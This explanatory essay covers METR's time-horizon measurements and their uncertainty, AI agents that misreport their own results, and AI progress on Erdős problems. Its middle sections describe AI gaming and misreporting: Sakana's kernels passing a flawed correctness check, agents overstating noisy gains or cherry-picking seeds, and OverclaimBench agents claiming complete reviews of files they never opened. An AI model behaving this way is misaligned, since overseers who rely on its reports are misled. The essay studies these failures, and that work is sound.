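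The contractors have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less. Unlike much office work, the tasks are also self-contained and have clear goals that software can check. A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chances can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

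### Fitting the curve

METR runs each model on each task several times, usually six or eight, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating. It then fits a curve to the results. In a slightly simplified form, the equation that METR uses is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic on a logarithmic time scale, where going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten to twenty. METR fits the curve by finding the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Each task from a large family of similar tasks gets less weight, so that one family can't dominate the fit.

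Suppose a model passes 80% of its runs on half-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. The two rates are equally far from 50%, so the curve crosses 50% halfway between them on the logarithmic scale, at √(0.5 × 8) = 2 hours. This is the model's time horizon, although none of its tasks took two hours. Its 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is only half an hour. The estimate depends as much on failures as on successes, because without tasks that the model usually fails, there is no evidence of where the curve falls.

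### Seven months, and the forecasts that followed

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, covered models from 2019 onward. GPT-2 could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leader in March 2025, could do tasks that take one about an hour. A doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 each year.

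The chart became a standard argument for expecting powerful AI soon. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*). According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, it is also a key reference for the International AI Safety Report.

People used the trend to revise forecasts in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought there were reasonably good arguments that models might reach a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. The horizon was a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than its historical rate, but without a very large jump. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours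 by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) calculated that at the long-run pace models would manage a 40-hour task in 2027 and a 160-hour task in 2028.

### Time Horizon 1.1

At the end of January 2026, METR released a new version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228, and it revised 53 others. The removed and revised tasks mostly had confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

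The new tasks changed the estimates for models METR had already measured. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a late 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for recent models made the trend steeper, and the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the three earliest models.

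METR also moved its tests to different software, which mattered less. On the old tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 after the move, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. For Claude Opus 4.5, the larger set of tasks reduced the upper limit of the confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

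### The regularization error

On 20 February METR published an estimate of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours.

The mistake involved regularization, which discourages extreme values by adding a penalty to the calculation. METR penalized large values of β, which made every curve somewhat flatter than the data warranted. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the test, so its curve falls to 50% only near the longest ones. If the curve is too flat, it reaches 50% at a longer task length, and the horizon is too long. For weak models, the error tended to shorten the horizon. According to METR, removing the penalty cut recent models' estimates by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

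### Why saturation widened the interval

On an ordinary benchmark the margin of error shrinks as scores approach 100%. A time horizon has no maximum, so its margin grows instead. The earlier two-point example can show how fast. Suppose a stronger model passes 95% of its runs on half-hour tasks. Its horizon then depends on its pass rate on eight-hour tasks as follows:

| Pass rate on eight-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
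|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 60% | 12 hours |
| 70% | 25 hours |
| 80% | 94 hours |

The first ten-point improvement adds about four hours to the horizon, and the last adds about 70. This example has no data beyond eight hours, so any longer horizon depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

METR's actual task set had a similar problem. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counts 19 tasks in the new version that take people longer than eight hours. (METR's figure of 31 probably includes tasks of exactly eight hours.) Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once in six tries, and four of them every time. No task in the set was longer than about 30 hours. A 60% pass rate on 19 tasks has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way, which in the two-point example corresponds to time horizons from about 5 to 150 hours.

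METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing new sets of tasks and runs at random from its data and refitting the curve each time. For Opus 4.6, this gave an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the original estimate of 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20.

### The figure people repeated

David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." But METR's chart showed each model as a single dot, and readers had to hover over the dot to see the confidence interval.

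Five days after the first estimate for Opus 4.6, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the latest results had "turned the dial from feverish to panicked". It also said METR had found AI getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had measured the length of certain software tasks, and a model that can do tasks twice as long is not twice as good in any general sense. Lee, who explained the interval carefully in April, thought the Opus 4.6 result had done a lot to create the impression that progress was accelerating. The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, the leader two months before, but the interval was too wide to tell how much of the jump was real.

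Exact-sounding figures had circulated before. In January, the description of AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with Rein, opened with the question of what it means for Claude Opus 4.5 to have a horizon of "4 hours and 50 minutes". The interval around that estimate at the time ran from just under two hours to 21 hours.

### How the analysis could have moved the estimate

After finding one mistake, METR checked how much its other choices affected its results. The results for Opus 4.6 come from METR's March 2026 sensitivity analysis, except for the first row.

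| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| First published estimate | about 14 h 30 min |
| Regularization error fixed | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | about 9 h |
| Same steepness for every model | a little over 8 h |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

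The strangest result is in the third row, where giving Opus 4.6 a better record shortened its 50% horizon. The model occasionally failed very easy tasks. On a steep logistic curve, such failures are almost impossible for a capable model, so the curve has to be flatter to fit them, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

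METR also tested which types of curve best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The type with the same steepness for every model did best, which is a reason to take its estimate of a little over eight hours seriously.

The private-task result came mostly from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.6 did much better on them than Opus 4.5, and passed every run of one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 is also good at other similar optimization problems, so METR thinks the scores are legitimate and that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

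METR's figures for how long tasks take humans were also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of the times from individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its own guesses fall within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest probably include many whose length METR has overestimated, which lengthens the strongest models' measured horizons. METR's adjustment for this is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out that the right correction was zero.

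These checks mostly lowered the estimate, but another source of error makes it too low. METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and gave up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

### The trend is firmer than the horizons

The doubling time is much less sensitive to these problems. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, it changed by less than 10% under every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same. However, if METR's better contractors tended to take the harder tasks, the human times would be wrong by different amounts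 for tasks of different lengths, which could change the doubling time. This possible bias remains untested.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that multiplying the human time by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. He found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

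This may explain part of the apparent speed-up in 2024. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes and that of o1, released that December, was about 40, so models crossed the flat stretch between the two. It can't explain the later growth from o1's 40 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, which is just over four doublings in 14 months, or one about every three and a half months. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the horizon doubled in less than five months. The size of the jump in February was very uncertain, but there was fairly good evidence that models were improving faster than the seven-month trend.

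### Forecasts that were still too low

Cotra based her forecast on the trend and still predicted too little progress. When she made the forecast on 14 January, the best time horizon was about five hours. She assumed roughly two doublings a year, which gave 20 hours, and raised this to 24 because the recent pace might be faster. Five weeks later, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about halfway to 24 hours.

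By early March Cotra, who had since joined METR, no longer thought it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. She considered the 12-hour estimate too noisy to take literally and was persuaded more by the count of long tasks, 14 of 19, which does not depend on the shape of any curve. She also pointed to agents that had written a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run), a job that would take a person weeks or months. Her new guess for December was a time horizon of more than 100 hours.

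In footnotes to the post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra shows how much the choice of period mattered. Extending the 2019–2025 trend from five hours gives a time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. The pace since 2024, which the original paper also reported, gives 43 hours, and the pace of 2025 alone gives 54. Cotra concluded that she should have used only the latest year. That makes sense in hindsight, but a trend fitted to one year rests on a handful of models, and Greenblatt had considered an even faster rise for 2025 that did not happen.

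Cotra also doubted that the time a task takes people would remain a meaningful measure of its difficulty. Debugging one failing test takes an hour because each step depends on the last, so extra people would not help. A month's work usually splits into parts that several people can do at once. Counting the mentions of horses in *Anna Karenina* might take one reader ten hours, but 300 people with a page each could finish in about a minute, so the task is long but not hard. If most very long software projects are really collections of shorter ones, an agent that can handle two-week tasks might also manage much larger projects, and its measured horizon would rise sharply. She thinks splitting projects this way probably won't fully work, because someone still has to divide them well.

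### What METR can measure now

METR doubled its stock of long tasks in January, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, already described the expanded set as "nearly saturated". On 8 May, METR added a notice to the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. It also listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without an estimate, though it attributed such gaps in general to limited staff time.

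Longer tasks are expensive to time. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, as Lee points out. Few experienced programmers can take a month off to do one.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week means 40 hours, models in 2026 reached the horizon that Lee's long-run extrapolation had predicted for 2027, and passed Cotra's January forecast but not her revised guess of more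 than 100 hours. These comparisons are rough because the new measurements use different tasks.

The update added much longer tasks, with estimates of how long they take people, and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the judgment tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both Newsroom America and Faisal report that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but that was its figure for models since 2024. Its headline figure was seven months.

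A day later, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such trends with data OpenAI and Google had released about AI use inside the companies. Naam converted another index of model ability to METR's scale. At 80% reliability, the resulting horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those from the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times as long. This is good evidence against reading a horizon on METR's tasks as the length of job an AI can take over at work. It is weaker evidence against METR's own measurements, because real research is messier than the test tasks and the converted horizons were not METR's. METR had warned that agents do worse on messy tasks, and had said it expected horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

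## AI systems that misreport their own results

In most of the cases so far, people ran the tests and reported the scores. Agents now also run experiments, interpret the results and write the summaries. In February 2025 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced that an agent had made graphics-chip programs run 10 to 100 times faster. Within about two days, outsiders showed that some of these programs had not done the full computation, and in a later test the average speedup was about 1.5 times. Studies published in 2026 found that agents often call an experiment a success when it isn't, and say they have read files they never opened.

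### What the AI CUDA Engineer was meant to do

AI models run mostly on graphics chips. Researchers usually build the models with PyTorch, a software library whose operations call ready-made chip programs known as kernels. A specialist can sometimes write a faster kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, for instance by merging several operations so that less data moves in and out of memory. Few people have this skill, so Sakana tried to automate the job.

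*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that used a language model to translate PyTorch operations into CUDA kernels. The system ran each kernel, compared its output with PyTorch's, and gave the model a summary of any error so that it could try again. Once a kernel worked, a group of models proposed 40 variations in ten rounds of four. In each round the models saw up to five earlier kernels that had passed, ordered from slowest to fastest.

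Sakana tested the agent on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that range from single operations to whole neural networks. The score for each task was

speed-up = PyTorch's running time / the new kernel's running time

A kernel counted only if its output matched PyTorch's within a small tolerance. The whole result therefore depended on the timing and on the code that compared the outputs.

The typical gain was modest. The agent's kernels matched or beat PyTorch's speed on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52x on those 186 and 1.34x on all 250. On whole networks, they were usually slower than code from PyTorch's automatic optimizer, running at a median of 0.92 times its speed.

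A few speed-ups were very large, including 57 times for multiplying by a diagonal matrix and 128 times for a task with a three-dimensional convolution, an operation used on data such as video. Speed-ups this large can be genuine. For example, a diagonal matrix is zero except along its diagonal, so a program can skip almost all the arithmetic. But that would mean the PyTorch version was wasteful, and it would not show that the agent could outdo a good programmer.

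### From announcement to apology

Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reported the company's claim that the system's kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster. ARPU's *Sakana AI Claims 100x Boost in AI Training Efficiency*, which summarized a Nikkei Asia story, reported a broader claim, that the system could speed up AI development itself by 10 to 100 times. The headline was also wrong about training, because Sakana had tested only the calculations needed to run a finished model, not the additional ones needed to train it.

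Sakana already knew that its system sometimes cheated. Halfacree's launch article mentions that the company had thrown out some early results for this reason. Lange and colleagues also say they checked their best kernels for accuracy on a range of inputs and looked for code that exploited the test, but these checks missed a serious fault.

Sakana had published the kernels, but programmers who ran them could not reproduce the speed-ups. The Twitter user main_horse found that the checking code had accepted kernels that did not do the full computation. *AI CUDA Engineer*, a user-written wiki page on Scrapbox, collects the reactions in Japan. On 21 February the AI researcher Shane Gu complained that Sakana had made a grand announcement without doing even intuitive tests. Another commenter replied that such faults can be detected only afterward and that this one was certainly not deliberate. The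 fault may have been hard to foresee, but a claimed hundredfold gain over widely used software was reason enough for Sakana to have someone else rerun the result before publishing it.

By 22 February, Japanese time, Sakana had confirmed the fault. It said the system could also exploit weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. It promised to revise the paper and wrote, "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers." Critics of Devin's Upwork video, who had only the video to work from, took a month to challenge it.

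The company's chief executive, David Ha, then told Nikkei Asia that he expected the gains to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That is 1.1 to 2 times as fast, compared with 10 to 100 times in the announcement. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported on 24 February that some of the kernels were bogus. Halfacree added Sakana's apology to the top of his article the same day, but the original claim is still in the headline.

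### How a rare fault can produce the best results

Sakana said in its apology that the system had avoided the correctness check "in a number of cases". An amended copy of the February paper, which credits main_horse, changes this to "a small percentage of cases". It still reports speed-ups of 50 times or more.

Even a small percentage of faulty kernels can distort the results of a search that keeps the fastest program. Suppose 2% of kernels pass without doing the full computation. With 40 independent attempts at a task, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. That kernel will probably be the fastest of the 40, since it does less work, and the search will pick it. In Sakana's system the attempts were not independent, because a kernel that passed could become an example for the next round, so one faulty kernel could lead to others.

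### The speed-ups that survived

Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised work in September 2025 as *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They first ran a newer version of the agent on 200 of the old KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13x. METR had already found about 40 tasks with exploitable flaws in the full benchmark. When Lange, Sun and colleagues excluded tasks with such flaws, the average fell to 1.49x.

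A single false speed-up of 120 times among 200 tasks raises the average by about 0.6 but hardly changes the median. The new agent's result of 1.49 is close to the February median of 1.52 and within the range that Ha gave Nikkei, though it is not a corrected version of the February result because the new agent used newer models. The median in the original paper gave readers a much better idea of what the agent could do than the announcement did.

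The revised paper also introduced a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. It checks each kernel with several kinds of input and starting conditions, measures running time in more than one way, and includes the calculations needed for training. The best speed-up on its tasks was 2.5 times, and the gains on the training calculations were smaller. Some kernels were tuned to one input size. Kernels for two simple operations performed worse when the size changed, while those for part of ResNet, an image-recognition network, stayed fast.

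Sakana also added AI models that check a kernel for errors before the system runs it. These judges were right 73% to 82% of the time on small test sets. For the calculations used to run a model, they raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%. Their accuracy is high enough to save computing time but far too low to replace running the kernel.

By August 2026 the original launch page, Sakana AI's *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, showed only the abstract of the revised paper, with no mention of the first claim or the apology. The February kernels were still in use in March 2026, when *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used Sakana's published collection of about 30,000 kernels as a comparison for its own agent. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest kernel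 marked as correct, checked whether it gamed the test, and if it did, moved on to the next fastest. Sakana had suggested using the collection to train other models, and a developer who skipped this screening could train a model on kernels that cheat.

### Improvements that were only noise

At Sakana the checking code was wrong. Agents can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct measurement, as Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-Endedness Bench*. They examined the logs of 119 runs in which agents had worked on research tasks. In eight of the runs, the agent was trying to beat the speed record for training nanoGPT, a small language model. It would change something, train the model, read the result and decide whether the change had helped. A model judge picked out these decisions, and the researchers compared them with the results in the logs.

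Only 16% of the experiments that agents called improvements had beaten the best result so far in that run. The agents still built on 91% of their supposed improvements. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 (60%) started from a gain that was not real. The agents mostly erred by overstating their results, since only 1% of the experiments they called failures were improvements.

The cause was random variation. Training the same model twice gives slightly different results, and on this task the difference was larger than the effect of most of the changes the agents tried. If an agent tries ten changes that do nothing and keeps the best result, that result will look better than average by about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise. Repeating the winning experiment a few times would usually expose the mistake.

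The figures come from only eight runs of one task, and the standard was demanding, since an agent may have meant only that a change beat its previous attempt, not its best one. But agents also did badly on Chip-Bench, where they improve hardware designs. There, 29% of the experiments they called improvements had set a new best, compared with 31% of those they made no comment on, so readers could not use an agent's verdict to tell which experiments had done so.

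Some agents went beyond honest mistakes. In a third set of runs, agents trained small language models to do well on a test. Shi and colleagues found that a few agents repeated the same training with different random starting points and kept the highest score. Others reported a score on part of the test as if it covered the whole test. Such scores can match the log and still mislead anyone who reads only the summary.

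### One success in fifteen

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tests whether agents can do research from beginning to end. It takes five prominent AI papers from 2025 and removes each paper's new method from its code, but keeps the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods. The agent has to invent a method that beats the older ones. The original scripts do the scoring, so the score doesn't depend on the agent's own assessment of its work.

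An agent based on GPT-5 beat the older methods in one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the smaller tasks on average. Garikaparthi and colleagues list overconfidence in weak hypotheses among its recurring failures, along with impatience and poor use of time. In the one successful run, the agent also beat the human researchers' published method. A company that released only that run could truthfully announce that its agent had outperformed the method in a prize-winning paper, and readers would have no way of knowing about the other 14 runs.

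With 15 runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 32%. GPT-5 is also an old model, so the result is weak evidence of what current agents can achieve. But newer models still overstated their results in their write-ups for a test of automated AI research that Epoch AI reported in October 2026.

### Reviews that agents said they had finished

An agent can also misreport what it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduced OverclaimBench to measure this. Agents had to review a set of files in five scenarios: planning a software team's work, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security, checking a cloud configuration and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. The files all fit within each model's context window. The prompts asked agents to say what their review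 had covered, and did not encourage them to lie or cut corners.

The researchers then searched the log for text from each file. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. If an agent had missed a file, a model judge decided whether its report falsely claimed a complete review, failed to mention the gap or admitted it. Each model did every scenario 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three that involved code.

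Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews they claimed to have read everything, in 27.5% they did not mention the unopened files, and in 19.6% they disclosed that the review was incomplete.

| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete reviews that claimed to be complete | Incomplete reviews that left out the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% |
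| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 73.7% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 51.7% | 13.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 62.7% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64.0% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56.4% | 39.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34.1% | 56.1% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |

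Smyth and colleagues' headline figure of 80.4% covers both reports that contain explicit false claims and reports that omit skipped files. The 52.8% figure counts only explicit false claims, so it is firmer evidence of misreporting. The distinction matters most for Grok-4.6, whose reports rarely contained a false claim but usually omitted the files it had skipped.

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their reviews were incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that the remaining files still needed review.

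These rates may not be typical of all agent work. The researchers chose large, scattered sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the scenarios mostly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. A false claim to have read a file is also different from a false claim about an experiment, although both can mislead someone who reads only the final report.

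Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame. If graders reward reports that look successful, a model can learn to claim success whether or not it has done the work. OpenAI gave this explanation for o3's false claims, and said it had reduced them by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, but without a comparable test of o3, that figure doesn't show how much the training helped.

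### Reading the log and rerunning the result

People who run an experiment usually see the raw results before they write about them. When an agent runs the experiment and writes it up, the person who publishes the result may see only the agent's summary. That person is even further removed from the raw results when the agent delegates work to other agents. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgment that Claude Opus 5 can pass on such agents' claims without checking them. In a separate experiment, they required six models to delegate. The agents opened more files, but they did not disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model.

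Comparing an agent's summary with its log can reveal that the agent never did the work behind a claim. This comparison would not have caught the fault at Sakana, because the log would have shown that the kernel ran and passed. To find the fault, someone had to rerun the kernels without relying on the company's checking code. A single rerun isn't enough for a noisy result, such as a small gain in training speed, because the rerun could also come out well by chance.

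Shi and colleagues used AI tools to write their analysis code and draft their paper, so they faced the same risk of misreported results. They compared some of the scored runs with the raw logs by hand and checked every figure in the paper against the code that produced it. They also released the converted logs, the model judge's answers and the scripts so others can repeat the analysis.

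## Low expectations overtaken: open mathematical problems and CORE-Bench

An exaggerated claim about AI can mislead people who believe it, and its later correction can lead them to underestimate what AI can do. In October 2025, OpenAI staff said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems in mathematics, but it had only found published solutions. Seven months later, a newer OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture from 1946. Low benchmark scores can also lead people to expect too little. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, rose from 42% to 95% without any change to the model.

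### Ten "previously unsolved" problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems. Some became famous and others attracted almost no attention. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. "Open" means Bloom doesn't know of a solution, though one may already exist. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 111 problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and some of the solutions were already years old.

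The claim about GPT-5 became stronger as people repeated it. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote on Twitter that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. That could be true even if the solutions were already in print. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote, "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems," and added that all had been open for decades. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that solved the problems, and he had not known about them.

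The phrase "found solutions" can mean either proving results or finding them in the literature. The Decoder reported that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had also used the phrase, although he knew what GPT-5 had done. The researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun of Meta mocked it. Both worked for OpenAI's competitors, but Bloom, whose objection was decisive, had no such interest.

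Olson (2025), in the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, drew a much broader lesson, writing that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". She also wrote that GPT-5 had taken answers from the internet and presented them as its own, but by Bloom's account it had pointed to other people's papers, and OpenAI's staff had presented these as discoveries. The episode was weak evidence about the path to superintelligence, because it didn't test whether GPT-5 could solve a problem that nobody had solved before.

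According to The Decoder, the important result was that GPT-5 was good at finding relevant papers, which is hard when fields use different terms for the same thing. It cited the mathematician Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, who thought that AI's most immediate use in mathematics was to speed up tedious work such as literature searches. That was a reasonable description of the tools in October 2025, but it was out of date within months.

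### The first new solutions

In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, now an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had studied some mathematics at college without finishing, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. The model made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. Price also had a new copy of the chatbot check each solution and repeated this until the argument seemed to hold, a process that a scaffold automates.

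On Christmas morning Barreto announced a solution to problem 333. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. By 4 January he and Price had a solution to problem 728, which asks when certain numbers are divisible by others, and nobody could find an earlier one. They confirmed the logic with Aristotle, a proof tool from the start-up Harmonic. Tao wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", although people had proved similar results by similar methods.

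Companies then worked through the list in bulk. That January a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had used its Gemini model to examine 700 conjectures marked as open. It solved four problems and found forgotten solutions to nine others, so most of its successes were rediscoveries like those that had embarrassed OpenAI. In May another DeepMind team reported that an agent had solved nine of 353 problems for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom found in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine results concerned seven problems and unambiguously settled only four of them. The proofs were sound, but the others were partial answers, variants or cases that depended on how one read the question.

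### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős proposed that the largest possible number grows only very slightly faster than n, and most mathematicians believed him. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows, using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before.

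OpenAI published the proof with comments from nine leading mathematicians. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the Annals of Mathematics, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". He also wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. Other mathematicians improved the result within weeks. Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture.

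Bloom's assessment is especially good evidence of how much had changed. He had criticized using his list as a benchmark, because many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. But less than a year after correcting OpenAI, he described the solutions to the unit distance problem and two other famous ones as "a watershed moment" in AI's ability to do meaningful mathematical research, in the paper with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying.

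### From 2 of 68 to 17 of 68

These announcements did not show how often AI succeeds because, as Tao complained in a lecture that summer, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom therefore built a benchmark from 68 open conjectures, which Bloom chose because he considered them especially difficult and interesting. Models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

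GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models settled none. It also disproved problem 1, a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 qualifies, while 1, 2, 3 does not, because 1 + 2 = 3. Starting at 1 and doubling gives a set of n numbers whose largest is 0.5 × 2ⁿ, and mathematicians had found sets whose largest is only about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that this fraction could not be made arbitrarily small, but GPT-6 Astra proved that it can be if n is large enough.

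That success does not count towards the 3%, because it cost $405, which was over the intended budget. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom used an older model's prices, which gave GPT-6 Astra almost twice the budget they intended. The success was found only because of this extra budget, and they later removed it from the score. In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, the model settled five of the 68 problems at a total cost of more than $220,000.

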